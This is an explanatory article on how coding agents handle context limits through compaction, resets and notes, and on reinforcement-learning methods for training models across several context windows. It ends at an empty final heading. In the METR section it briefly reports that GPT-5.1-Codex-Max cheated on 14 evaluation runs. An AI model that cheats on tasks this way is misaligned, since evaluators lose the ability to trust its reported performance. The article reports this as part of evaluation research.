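# Training models to keep working across context resets and compaction

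## Context windows, compaction and resets

A coding agent is a language model that can run commands and edit files until it has finished a programming task. Moving a company's billing program from one database to another, for example, might generate a million tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one) through reading, editing and testing. An agent that can attend to 200,000 tokens at a time would reach its limit about a fifth of the way through. It would then have to continue without most of what it had read and done so far. Until 2025, the software around the model made most of the decisions about what to carry over. Since then, some developers have trained models to make some of those decisions themselves.

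### The agent loop

The limit of 200,000 tokens is the model's context window, the most text the model can take into account at once. Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an account of OpenAI's coding agent, that input and output share this window. Standing instructions, tool descriptions, every tool result and the model's own reasoning all take up space in it, according to *Context windows*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation. The newer Claude models have windows of a million tokens, and the others have 200,000.

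The model keeps no working memory between calls, so any information it needs about its task must be in the text it receives. The harness, which some writers call a scaffold, is the software that assembles this text, calls the model, runs its tools and manages its context. In Bolin's description, the harness sends the model a prompt, and the model replies with either a final answer or a request to use a tool, such as running a command. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, appends the request and the output to the prompt, and sends the whole prompt back. Each new prompt is therefore an exact copy of the previous one with more text added at the end.

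Suppose the billing job's instructions and tool descriptions take 10,000 tokens, and every step adds 2,500, most of it tool output. The job needs 400 steps, but the window is full after 76. If the harness does nothing, the run ends there with an error.

### Compaction, resets and notes

Compaction means replacing most of the agent's history with a summary so the same run can continue. Harnesses usually do this shortly before the window is full. The UK AI Security Institute's *Compaction*, the documentation for a testing framework, gives a default trigger of 90% of the window. In the billing job that is 180,000 tokens, which the agent reaches after 68 steps. The model then writes a summary of, say, 5,000 tokens, the harness replaces 170,000 tokens of history with it, and step 69 begins with 15,000 tokens in the window. The agent finishes the job after five or six compactions.

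The information that survives compaction depends on the summary and on what the harness keeps alongside it. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes the process in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The model keeps architectural decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details, and drops redundant tool output. The harness then adds the five files the agent opened most recently. Developers can also keep the last few turns word for word, as Anthropic's *Compaction overview* explains. OpenAI returns the compacted history as an encrypted item that people cannot read, so outsiders cannot directly check what it contains.

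The detail lost in compaction is usually one whose importance becomes clear only later. Suppose an agent finds at step 30 that one test fails when dates lack a time zone, and that the obvious fix breaks the invoices. The summary at step 68 might record only that the date test now passes. At step 200 the same problem appears in another file, and the agent tries the obvious fix again. Repeated compaction makes this worse because the second summary condenses the first. OpenAI acknowledges in *GPT-6 Astra*, its September 2026 announcement of that model, that each compaction can leave out why a fix failed.

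A context reset clears the window entirely and starts a fresh agent from written handoff material. In the billing job, the harness would stop the agent at step 68 and start a new one with the standing instructions and a document listing which tables have moved, which tests fail and what to do next. The code on disk survives, as it does under compaction, but the conversation does not, so all the new agent can learn about the dates is what the handoff or the code records. In a 2026 post about agents that build whole applications, Anthropic lists the drawbacks of resets as extra coordination, extra tokens and delay. The benefit is that the new agent starts without the old conversation filling its window. Some models had begun to wrap up their work early as they approached what they took to be their context limit. Anthropic calls this tendency context anxiety, and compaction alone was not enough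 to deal with it in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Compaction that keeps no recent turns is similar to a reset, since both leave the model with its instructions and a few pages of text. The remaining difference is that the handoff used in a reset has to make sense to a reader who was never part of the conversation, while a compaction summary is meant to continue it.

An agent can also keep notes in files, which it writes as it works rather than when space runs out. In a progress file, for example, it records what is done and what comes next, for a later session to read. If the agent writes down the trouble with the dates at step 30, that line stays unchanged through any number of compactions. Notes free no space by themselves, so a harness combines them with one of the other methods. A progress file can serve as the handoff for a reset, and the British framework can warn the model to save what it needs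 before a compaction. Notes help only if the agent writes down the relevant details and they are read later. Models can be good at this with little help. Anthropic describes Claude playing the video game Pokémon with notes that it consulted after each reset. Claude made maps and lists of achievements without being told how to organize them.

A harness can also store the full history outside the window. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that compaction and trimming irreversibly discard some of the context, and that it is hard to know in advance which tokens a later step will need. Anthropic's hosted agent service therefore keeps a log of every event, and the agent can fetch any part of it. OpenAI's coding agent has a similar experimental feature that lets GPT-6 Astra keep notes across windows and search earlier windows for what the notes omit.

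However, agents do not always retrieve information that has been removed from their context, even when they have a tool for it. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, ran four models in a simple harness whose parts could be switched on and off. One part replaced old tool outputs with short stubs, and another gave the agent a tool for getting the originals back. In 36 of the 64 configurations with that tool, no agent used it. On average, success rates were only 0.36 percentage points lower with the tool than without it. The four models were three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3 and one model from Mistral. A model trained to search its own history may well behave differently.

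### Why a larger window is not enough

A million-token window would hold nearly all of the billing job, but a job three times the size would overflow it. Fan and colleagues compared agents that had some form of context management with agents that stopped when the window was full, using several window sizes on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. With a window of 32,000 tokens, management raised the success rate by 35.7 percentage points, averaged over the four models. The gain was 15.9 points at 64,000 tokens, 5.5 at 96,000 and only 2.7 at 128,000. Over the same range, the share of unmanaged runs that overflowed fell from 78.7% to 8.7%, so most of the benefit came from letting runs continue that would otherwise have stopped. These tasks are fairly short, though. At 128,000 tokens the median run of the largest model took just over 70 steps, so these results are no reason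 to expect the gain to stay small on a job of 400 steps.

A model can also perform worse as its context window fills. In *Context Rot* (2025), Chroma, a company that works on retrieval for AI applications, tested 18 models on tasks where only the length of the input changed. Reliability fell as the input grew, even on tasks as simple as copying out a series of repeated words, and it fell further when the text contained statements that resembled the right answer. For code, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an earlier test of nine models whose results worsened substantially beyond 32,000 tokens, although their windows ranged from 128,000 to a million tokens.

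Part of the explanation is in how the models read. To produce each token, a model distributes a fixed amount of attention over the tokens before it. If the passage it needs has the score $s^*$ and every other token $j$ has a score $s_j$, the passage's share is

$$a^* = \frac{e^{s^*}}{e^{s^*} + \sum_{j \neq *} e^{s_j}}.$$

Suppose the passage scores 5 and 10,000 unrelated tokens score −6 each. The passage still gets 86% of the attention. Adding five near-copies that also score 5 reduces its share to 16%. On this account, similar text draws far more attention away from the passage than a large amount of unrelated text does.

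*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) tested five small open models by hiding a statement in a long text, such as one giving the secret code for a river. With 32,000 tokens of neutral filler, one of the models found the code at least 96% of the time. When Liu filled the same space with statements of the same form, some giving the river a different code, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%.

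Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) had reached a different conclusion in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They found that a model could recite a problem perfectly from a long input and still solve it less often than in a short one. One model repeated 970 of 1,000 questions exactly from inputs of 30,000 tokens, yet its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%. The loss persisted when they masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it. Liu objects to the masking experiment because masking leaves a long gap in the token positions, which never occurs in training. In the river task, masking the filler lowered the score by 46 points, while leaving it visible did not lower the score. This is a good objection, but it applies only to the masking test. Liu also found that padding exam questions with blank space lowered one model's score from 59.1% to 36.0%. Competition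 seems to explain most of the difficulty in finding information, but length may still do some harm to reasoning.

*StateTape* (2026) notes that a coding agent's own edits change what its earlier evidence means. By step 60, the window for the billing job may hold four versions of the same file and a dozen test reports, most of them out of date and competing with the current ones.

Newer models handle long contexts much better, at least in retrieval. In one OpenAI test, the model must find one particular item among eight similar ones in a long conversation. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% with 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% with 512,000 to a million, compared with 91.5% and 73.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, thought OpenAI might have solved one of the lasting problems with long contexts.

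Working for a long time takes more than finding passages in the context. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, studied agents that search the web for the answer to a hard question. Long before the window was full, the agents gave up or offered a wrong answer that they had described as doubtful in their reasoning. With GLM-4.7, which has a window of about 200,000 tokens, this happened in 58.2% of runs on one benchmark. Prompting the model to keep searching reduced the rate only to 57.8%. Compacting the history at 32,000 tokens reduced it to 1.4% and raised accuracy from 33.8% to 49.0%, though 41.6% of the compacted runs now reached the limit of 100 turns without any answer. The window was never close to full, so preventing overflow can't explain the improvement. Records of failed attempts seem to make further failure more likely,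 and compaction removes them.

### Reinforcement learning in brief

Developers first train a language model to predict text. Later they improve it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes whatever led to success more likely. The policy is the model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text in the context window. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task during training, however many context windows it spans. The reward is a number that scores the attempt. For a programming task, the simplest reward is 1 if the program passes a set of tests and 0 if it fails.

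After a rollout, training changes the model's parameters, written $\theta$, roughly in proportion to

$$(R - b)\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid c_t).$$

Here $a_t$ is the $t$-th token the model wrote, $c_t$ is what the context window held when the model wrote it, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid c_t)$ is the probability the policy gave that token. The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction in which changing the parameters would make the token more likely. $R$ is the reward, and $b$ is a baseline, usually the average reward over several attempts at the same task. If a pass earns 1, a failure earns 0, and one attempt in four passes, the baseline is 0.25. Tokens in the successful rollout are then weighted by +0.75, and tokens in the failed ones by −0.25.

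The update reinforces every token the policy wrote in a successful rollout equally, including those in pointless steps. Over many tasks, the effect on pointless steps roughly cancels out because they also appear in failed rollouts. Tool output is part of $c_t$, but it is left out of the update because the policy did not write it.

The model writes the summary itself, so developers can include the summary's tokens in the sum and use the outcome of the task to train how the model summarizes. In *AutoCompact*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) also made the decision of when to compact part of the policy. They first trained a coding agent on runs in which a judge had corrected its poor compactions, then used reinforcement learning with task success as the reward.

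OpenAI says that it trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to work across several windows, while Anthropic used a harness built around progress files to get Claude models through long projects. Stronger models may also write better summaries and notes without being trained to. Anthropic's post treats every component of a harness as an assumption about what the model cannot do on its own, and such assumptions go out of date. When an agent stays coherent through all six windows of the billing job, it is therefore unclear how much of that comes from the harness, how much from training across compactions, and how much from the model's general ability.

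## What OpenAI means by "natively trained" in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

On November 19, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model for its coding agent, Codex. *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) describes it as OpenAI's first model "natively trained to operate across multiple context windows through a process called compaction". Codex automatically compacts a session when it nears the context window's limit, and does so repeatedly until the task is complete. OpenAI said the model could work coherently over millions of tokens in a single task and had worked for more than 24 hours at a time in internal evaluations.

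OpenAI did not say how many runs lasted that long, what share of them succeeded or how many context windows they filled. Hours are also a poor measure of how much context a run uses, since an agent can spend much of a day waiting for builds and tests. The announcement's one example of a long run is a shortened, sped-up video of the model reorganizing Codex's source code.

OpenAI did not publish the method or reward it used to train the model for compaction, or a comparison with a version that had not had this training. The *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) gives more detail about another part of the training, in which a simulated user made conflicting edits to the code during reinforcement learning. The model received positive reinforcement if it did not revert those edits.

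### Four possible meanings

The announcement confused many programmers. Willison noted in *Building more with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* that Claude Code already summarized earlier turns automatically when its context ran out, so it was unclear whether OpenAI's model did something new or did the same thing better. "Natively trained" could mean at least four things.

The weakest reading is that OpenAI runs the model with compaction switched on. A developer can do this with any model, including one that never saw a summary in training. OpenAI's text plainly supports this reading, since OpenAI describes automatic compaction in Codex and notes that compaction was on in all the evaluations it reported. But this reading is only about the harness, so it doesn't explain OpenAI's claim about training.

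A second possibility is that OpenAI trained the model on compacted histories, and it is hard to read "trained to operate across multiple context windows" in any other way. After a compaction, the agent has to continue from a summary of steps it can no longer see. A model trained only on unbroken histories has had little practice at this, so it might repeat finished work or trust a line in the summary that it ought to check. The training method is still unclear. OpenAI could have trained the model to imitate good examples of work that continued from a summary, or it could have used reinforcement learning with compaction inside the rollouts.

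Third, training might have rewarded the summaries themselves, making the model more likely to write the kind of summary that led to success. This does not follow from the second meaning, because a developer could have a different model write the summaries, or leave their tokens out of the update, and the agent would then learn to read summaries without learning to write them. OpenAI says that compaction prunes the history while keeping the most important context, but any summary has that aim, whether or not the model was trained to write it. OpenAI's current developer guide refers to settings that apply while the model "produces the summary", so the model apparently writes it. Whether training ever scored the summaries is not public.

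The strongest reading of "natively trained" is that the model learned to choose when to compact, as the agent in *AutoCompact* did. OpenAI's announcement suggests this by describing the model as compacting its own session. However, the same sentence ties compaction to nearing the window's limit, which a harness can detect by counting tokens. OpenAI also writes in the system card that compaction "requires scaffolding" to make use of several windows. A rule in the software therefore seems to set the timing in the product, though this doesn't rule out some training on when to compact.

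OpenAI's text therefore supports the first meaning directly and the second in general terms. It doesn't address the third and gives little support for the fourth.

### The benchmark scores

OpenAI published three benchmark scores for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max alongside those of its predecessor, GPT-5.1-Codex. SWE-Lancer consists of paid software jobs, which OpenAI grades with end-to-end tests, and Terminal-Bench 2.0 contains command-line tasks.

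| Benchmark | GPT-5.1-Codex, "high" effort | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, "xhigh" effort | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 73.7% | 77.9% | 4.2 |
| SWE-Lancer | 66.3% | 79.9% | 13.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 52.8% | 58.1% | 5.3 |

These differences cannot isolate the effect of training across windows, because other things changed too. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was built on an updated version of OpenAI's foundational reasoning model. It also ran at "xhigh", a new setting that gives the model longer to think, while its predecessor ran at "high". Willison reports that the new model scored 76.5% on SWE-bench Verified at "high". At that setting its lead shrinks from 4.2 points to 2.8, or about 14 of the 500 tasks, so a third of the published gain on this benchmark came from the extra thinking.

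The other two benchmarks have no equal-effort scores. OpenAI ran Terminal-Bench in Codex CLI, the command-line version of its agent, and the new model's training included tasks meant to make it a better collaborator in that tool. The 5.3-point gain there could come from familiarity with the tool.

Compaction also probably affected few of the SWE-bench runs. In Fan and colleagues' tests on the same benchmark, few runs exceeded a context window of 128,000 tokens. Their models were different and probably wrote less, so this may not carry over to a model at "xhigh" reasoning effort. OpenAI did not report how many of its runs triggered compaction, or whether GPT-5.1-Codex could also use it.

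A clean test would compare two copies of one model, trained identically except that only one copy's rollouts included compaction. Both copies would then run with compaction, in the same harness and at the same effort. OpenAI has published no such test for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

### Results that OpenAI credits to compaction

OpenAI's system card credits compaction with much of the model's improvement in cybersecurity. This is plausible, because an agent looking for a way into a system tries many commands, and their long logs soon fill the context window. OpenAI allowed the model up to ten context windows in these evaluations.

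One evaluation used professional-level "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must break into software to find a hidden string. OpenAI ran 16 attempts at each challenge and measured how often at least one attempt in a set of 12 succeeded. In another evaluation, CVE-Bench, the model had to find and exploit flaws in real web applications. OpenAI ran 34 of its 40 challenges, gave the model no source code or description of the flaw, and scored it on single attempts. OpenAI reports that the model did significantly better than earlier models on both evaluations because it could keep working across several context windows.

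The third evaluation, Cyber Range, tests whether the model can carry out a complete attack on an emulated network, with 16 trials for each scenario. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed six of the eight scenarios with published results, partly passed a seventh and failed the hardest. It passed all four of the scenarios that also have results for earlier models, while GPT-5-Codex passed two, GPT-5.1 one and GPT-5 none.

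OpenAI gives no results for the same model with compaction off, and does not say whether the earlier models could use ten windows. An agent with ten windows has far more room to try things than an agent with one. Even if OpenAI is right about the cause, the gain may come from that extra room, which compaction provides with or without special training.

A test by Irregular, a security company, is consistent with this. Irregular's harness supported compaction, but the company had little time to experiment with it and did not make full use of it. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 9 of 17 medium ones and none of the 6 hard ones. GPT-5, an older model, solved 17, 11 and 1. The new model's advantage disappeared when it made little use of extra windows, but this is only suggestive because Irregular and OpenAI used different challenges.

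The system card contains one direct comparison of the model with and without compaction. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, ran its full set of evaluations, then enabled compaction and reran every task configuration in which at least one attempt had exceeded 100,000 tokens. Performance improved slightly overall but got worse in some settings. The card does not give the size of the improvement. Apollo used the same trained model both times, so the comparison cannot show what the training added.

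### METR's evaluation

METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI agents work on their own, tested the model over two weeks before its release. METR gives agents 170 tasks, mostly in software and AI research, and has estimates of how long each would take a skilled person. It then fits a curve relating each agent's success rate to this task length. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

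At a 50% success rate, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes (95% confidence interval 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes), compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. At an 80% success rate, it was about 30 minutes, compared with 26 for GPT-5. METR judged the improvement to be in line with the existing trend. The comparison between the two models is less uncertain than the wide interval suggests, because much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks and affects both models alike.

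METR counted 14 runs as failures because the model had cheated. Counting them as successes would raise the estimated horizon to about 3 hours 50 minutes. Leaving out seven faulty tasks would raise it to 3 hours 28 minutes, but GPT-5's horizon would rise by the same proportion.

METR allowed up to 32 million tokens per attempt, its largest budget to that point. The model used the tokens productively, although the benefit was modest beyond 5 million. METR also set two software projects, a stargazing planner and a text-based adventure game, that it thought would each take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours. The model failed all five attempts at each, counting three by an early version, and so did GPT-5. One attempt at the planner got notably further than GPT-5 had. An agent that can keep working for 24 hours, as in OpenAI's runs, may still be unable to finish what a person could do in that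 time.

METR also checked whether the model would do better in Codex itself or in a simple harness with automatic compaction. It seemed to do worse in both than in METR's usual harness, and in Codex its estimated horizon fell below an hour. This is surprising because OpenAI recommends the model only for Codex-like environments. However, METR could not run the alternatives on exactly the same tasks, and it had spent much less time refining the compaction harness than its usual one. METR suspected that Codex was designed for somewhat different workflows.

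A later experiment makes that explanation more likely. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested GPT-5, which predates OpenAI's claim of native training, in both Codex and Triframe, a METR harness. Before each action in Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice, several propose actions and others rate the proposals. When METR repeatedly resampled the results, Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5% of the samples, and the difference was not statistically significant. GPT-5 often ended its runs in Codex by offering further help, although no user was present. Codex seems better suited to working with a person than to unattended tests, so GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's low score in Codex is weak evidence against its training.

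OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

### Compaction in later OpenAI models

OpenAI kept the feature and extended it beyond the Codex models. On December 18, 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025) listed improvements on long tasks "through context compaction" among the new model's advances. The *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) called them "further improvements". Neither phrase makes clear whether the improvements came from better training or better software.

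The general-purpose GPT-5.2 could also use compaction, through a new service for developers. OpenAI's prompting guide for that model, as quoted by Willison, describes the process as a "loss-aware compression pass" over the conversation. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, a guide to a model from March 2026, calls GPT-5.4 the "first mainline model trained to support compaction". If both statements are accurate, GPT-5.2 could use compaction without having been trained to support it, so OpenAI appears to use "trained" to mean more than running a model with the feature on. This is the best evidence in OpenAI's own documents that the claim about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max went beyond the first meaning, though it does not show what the training involved.

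GPT-5.4 also introduced a context window of up to a million tokens, so tasks could run much longer before they needed compaction. This makes it harder to tell how much the compaction training contributed to the model's performance on long tasks.

In September 2026, OpenAI began to move away from relying on a single summary with GPT-6 Astra. It said the experimental notes and searchable history in Codex would become the default for Astra within weeks. It also reported that Astra completed 63.9% of OpenAI's internal database migration tasks, compared with 42.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The billing job is a task of this kind. OpenAI did not say whether the notes were in use, so we can't credit the notes for the result.

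OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists ordinary compaction among the capabilities carried over from GPT-5.6, and describes Astra as generally better than earlier models at staying coherent during long tasks. The guide says that OpenAI trained Astra to divide work among subagents, but makes no similar statement about compaction or notes.

OpenAI describes three ways for developers to use compaction. They can set a threshold, such as 200,000 tokens, at which OpenAI's servers compact the conversation automatically. They can add an explicit trigger to a request to compact immediately. Or they can send the whole window to a separate service, which returns a shorter one to use in the next request. The window they send must still fit within the model's limit, so they have to send it before it overflows. In all three cases the developer or the server determines the timing, which again counts against the fourth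 meaning, at least for models used through this interface.

The shortened window can contain more than the summary. A sample response from OpenAI repeats the user's original request word for word, followed by the encrypted item, which carries forward important parts of the earlier state and of the model's reasoning. What else is kept depends partly on how compaction is triggered. If a developer adds a tool mid-conversation, automatic compaction keeps the tool's description, but explicitly triggered compaction does not, and the developer has to supply it again. A model could therefore write an excellent summary and still fail at the next step because the surrounding software had dropped a tool.

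The encryption keeps outsiders from reading the summaries, but they can still measure how well the agent works after compaction. A researcher could run one OpenAI model on the same long tasks twice, once with OpenAI's compaction and once with a plain-text summary generated using the researcher's own prompt. That would test OpenAI's compaction method. Testing the effect of the training would require a copy of the model trained without it, which only OpenAI could make.

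## How a model is trained across several context windows

OpenAI has not published how it trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to work across context windows. Cursor, which makes a code editor, and several research groups have described their methods. Most of these methods use compaction-aware training, a form of reinforcement learning in which the harness compacts each rollout the same way it will when people use the model.

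### One compacted rollout

In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained one of their coding agents with a window of 80,000 tokens. Suppose that agent attempts the billing job, which starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and adds 2,500 at every step. After 24 steps, fewer than 10,240 tokens remain, so the harness adds a fixed instruction to write a summary covering the goal, the work done so far, important observations, unresolved errors and likely next steps. The model writes a summary of, say, 2,000 tokens. The harness then builds a new context from the standing instructions, the summary and the last two steps word for word, and the agent begins step 25 with 17,000 tokens in its window.

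This repeats about every 22 steps, up to a limit of three compactions. At the end, the harness checks the agent's work, and the whole rollout gets one reward. In this example, the agent gets through about 93 steps, compared with 28 in a single window. The billing job's 400 steps would need a higher compaction limit.

Compaction divides the rollout into segments, and the model writes each one within a single unbroken context. This example has four segments of work and three of summary writing. Each segment fits in the window, so training can process it like an ordinary short attempt. The update described earlier adds up a term for every token the model wrote, given what the window held at that moment. Compaction changes only what the window held, which for a token in step 30 is the instructions, the first summary and steps 23 to 29. The sum can therefore include tokens from all seven segments,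 although no window held them all. Lu, Sun and colleagues (2025) proved in *Scaling LLM Multi-turn RL with End-to-end Summarization-based Context Management* that the gradient for a whole rollout is exactly the sum of the gradients for its parts, so existing training software needs little change.

Because the model writes the summary, the final reward can also train how it does so. Suppose the agent makes eight attempts at the billing job and discovers the trouble with time zones in all of them. In three attempts, the first summary warns that the obvious fix breaks the invoices, and two of those attempts succeed. Only one of the other five succeeds. The baseline is three successes in eight, or 0.375, so each success has a weight of +0.625 and each failure −0.375. The weights add up to +0.875 for the three summaries with the warning and −0.875 for the five without it. Training therefore makes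 such warnings more likely, although no one told the model to include them.

The choice of summarizer can matter a good deal. When Li and colleagues changed only the model that wrote a coding agent's summaries, the agent's success rate on SWE-bench Verified ranged from 49.0% to 55.5%.

Shao, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *FoldAct*, object to treating a summary as an ordinary action, because it changes what the agent sees at every later step. As the model's summaries change during training, its inputs change too, which can make training unstable. Their method computes separate losses for summary tokens and action tokens, and adds a term that keeps the agent's behavior consistent with what it would do given the full history. I think the objection is a practical warning more than a flaw in the theory, since every action in reinforcement learning affects what the agent sees next.

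### Cursor's Composer

Cursor uses this kind of training for Composer, its coding model. Cassano and Rush, in *Training Composer for longer horizons*, describe a loop of four steps:

1. Composer works until its context reaches a fixed number of tokens.
2. The harness inserts a request to summarize the context.
3. Composer thinks about what to keep, then writes the summary.
4. Composer resumes from the summary and some state that the harness supplies, such as the current plan, the remaining tasks and the number of earlier summaries.

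Every token that Composer wrote in the chain, including the summaries, then receives the final reward. On hard tasks Composer often summarizes several times.

According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the method first appeared in Composer 1.5. For Composer 2, Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, a model with about a trillion parameters, and trained it further on code before reinforcement learning. The reward reflects whether the code works, how concise it is and how well it follows good engineering practice. It also includes a penalty that grows with the tokens, tool calls and turns a rollout uses. A summary that makes Composer repeat earlier work can therefore lower its reward even if the final code is correct.

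Cursor runs this training in the same harness that its users have, with equivalent tools, so Composer gets the same summary request and restored state in training as in use. However, it may come to depend on them. For example, if the harness always restores the plan, a summary that omits the plan does no harm in training but could cause problems in another harness.

Cassano and Rush compared Composer's own summaries with those produced by a carefully tuned prompt, which was thousands of tokens long and listed what a summary should preserve. They used hard software tasks and triggered compaction at 80,000 tokens in one test and at 40,000 in the other. In both tests, Composer's own summaries led to half as much error from compaction, presumably meaning the drop in score it causes, and used a fifth as many tokens.

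This is a good result against a serious alternative, but it comes from Cursor's own benchmark, CursorBench, which outsiders can't rerun. The tasks come from the company's engineering work and have some advantages over those in public benchmarks. The median task changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two versions of SWE-bench, and the tasks are not in public code that a model might have memorized.

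It is also unclear whether Composer learned to write better summaries or became familiar with their format. It was trained to resume from its own short summaries, so the long, structured ones from the tuned prompt may have been harder for it to use. Cassano and Rush didn't compare Composer with a copy trained without compaction, either.

An early version of Composer reportedly got the game Doom running on an emulated processor, a Terminal-Bench 2.0 task that several powerful models fail. It took 170 turns and summarized its own work along the way. This single success shows that such a run is possible but doesn't establish how often one would succeed.

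### Training the agent or the summarizer alone

A developer can also train the writing of summaries and the work that follows them separately.

*ReSum* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a web-search agent, but not the separate model that summarizes its history. When the agent's 32,000-token window is nearly full, the summarizer writes a summary, and the agent starts again with only the question and that summary. The summarizer had already been trained on more than 9,000 examples produced with a larger model. A judge model checks the final answer, and the result is used as the reward for every segment of the run. The agent can still influence its summaries by gathering evidence that the summarizer can use.

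Before any such training, ReSum improved results by 4.5% on average over agents that kept their whole history. Reinforcement learning added a further 8.2%. Some of that second gain may come from the agents getting better at searching in general.

Developers who use a closed model can't train the agent, but they can train another model to manage its context. Yi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Agent-Compatible Context Management for Long-Horizon Tasks*, trained a four-billion-parameter manager that can rewrite, merge or delete any message in the agent's context after each step. Its reward depends on the agent's final answer, with penalties if the context grows too long or the agent makes the same tool call twice in a row. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard research questions with a fixed collection of documents, the manager raised average accuracy across four agents from 24.2% to 33.6%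 without any change to the agents themselves. An untrained manager lowered it to 22.0%.

Kimi-K2 gained the most, rising from 18.6% to 36.2%. Without the manager, 42.6% of its tool calls were repetitive. The manager reduced this repetition by recording what the agent had already tried.

The managers also learned to keep different amounts of context for different agents. The one for DeepSeek-V3, the weakest agent on its own, kept about 1,900 tokens on average, while the one for GLM-4.5-Air, the strongest, kept about 7,000. The best summary therefore seems to depend partly on which agent will use it. Even so, a manager trained with one agent improved the results of a different agent in 23 of 28 pairings. The experiments did not include coding, and calling the manager at every step takes extra compute and time.

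A summarizer can also learn without any task outcomes. In *SumOne*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) hide random passages of an agent's history and reward the summarizer when another model can reconstruct them from the summary. This makes training simpler and independent of any particular agent, but the agent may never need the randomly chosen passages again. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) likewise trains only the summarizer and freezes the model that solves the problem.

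In *Remember When It Matters*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) leave the history in place and have a second model insert reminders when they seem useful. This raised success on Terminal-Bench 2.0 by 8.3 percentage points without changing the agent. They also trained an open model to write the reminders, but what it learned carried over only partly to that benchmark.

### Training both together

In SUPO, the method that Lu and colleagues developed, one model does the task and writes the summaries, and reinforcement learning trains it to do both. They define compaction as a rule for what the model sees next. Let $s_t$ be the context at step $t$, $a_t$ what the model writes, $o_t$ the tool's output, $v$ the instruction to summarize and $L$ the length that triggers it. Then

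$$s_{t+1} = \begin{cases} (s_t, a_t, o_t) & \text{if this is shorter than } L \text{ and } s_t \text{ does not contain } v,\\ (s_t, a_t, o_t, v) & \text{if it has reached } L \text{ and } s_t \text{ does not contain } v,\\ (s_1, a_t) & \text{if } s_t \text{ contains } v. \end{cases}$$

The first line is the ordinary agent loop. In the second, the harness adds the instruction to summarize. In the third, $a_t$ is the summary, and the next context contains only the original prompt $s_1$ and this summary. SUPO keeps no recent steps word for word, so its summaries have to contain more information than those in CompactionRL.

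A model trained this way can use up to 320,000 tokens in one attempt, spread across ten windows of 32,000 tokens. *Beyond the Context Window*, a poster on the method by Lu, Sun and colleagues, reports that the model made an average of 74.9 tool calls per task on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 27.8 for a model trained in a single window of the same size. The researchers also had to exclude rollouts that used up their steps or summaries without giving an answer, because the model's summarizing broke down when those rollouts were included.

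CompactionRL trains both skills, as Composer's training does. *RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026) adds a second reward for summaries that let the agent behave much as it would have with the full history.

### Folding away a subtask

An agent can also keep its context short by keeping the details of a subtask out of its main history. *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the agent one tool to open a branch with instructions for a subtask, and another to close the branch and return a short message about the outcome. The harness then removes everything in between from the agent's context. In the billing job, the agent might open a branch to find every piece of code that reads the invoice table, search 60 files, and return a list of the four relevant ones.

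In this method, the agent decides when a subtask ends, and compaction happens at that point. Sun and colleagues found that agents rewarded only for success did too much work in the main history or carried on with the next subtask inside an old branch. The researchers therefore added penalties for letting the main history fill more than half the window, for straying from a branch's subtask, and for failed tool calls.

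A 36-billion-parameter model was trained with a context window of about 32,000 tokens and up to ten branches. The table shows its success rates after reinforcement learning, along with those of other agents trained from the same base model.

| Agent after reinforcement learning | Window in tokens | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 327,000 | 54.0% | 57.4% |
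| Summary when the window is full | 32,000 | 52.7% | 55.0% |
| Folding, rewarded for success only | 32,000 | 56.7% | 56.4% |
| Folding, with the added penalties | 32,000 | 62.0% | 58.0% |

Folding clearly beat the full history on the research questions, although there were only 150 of them. On the coding tasks it led by three tasks in 500, which is still useful because the full history had a window ten times as large. The penalties account for more than half of folding's lead over summaries on both benchmarks, so the choice of reward mattered at least as much as the branches. The later conference version, *Scaling Long-Horizon Agent via Context Folding*, calls the training method FoldPO.

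### Learning when to compact

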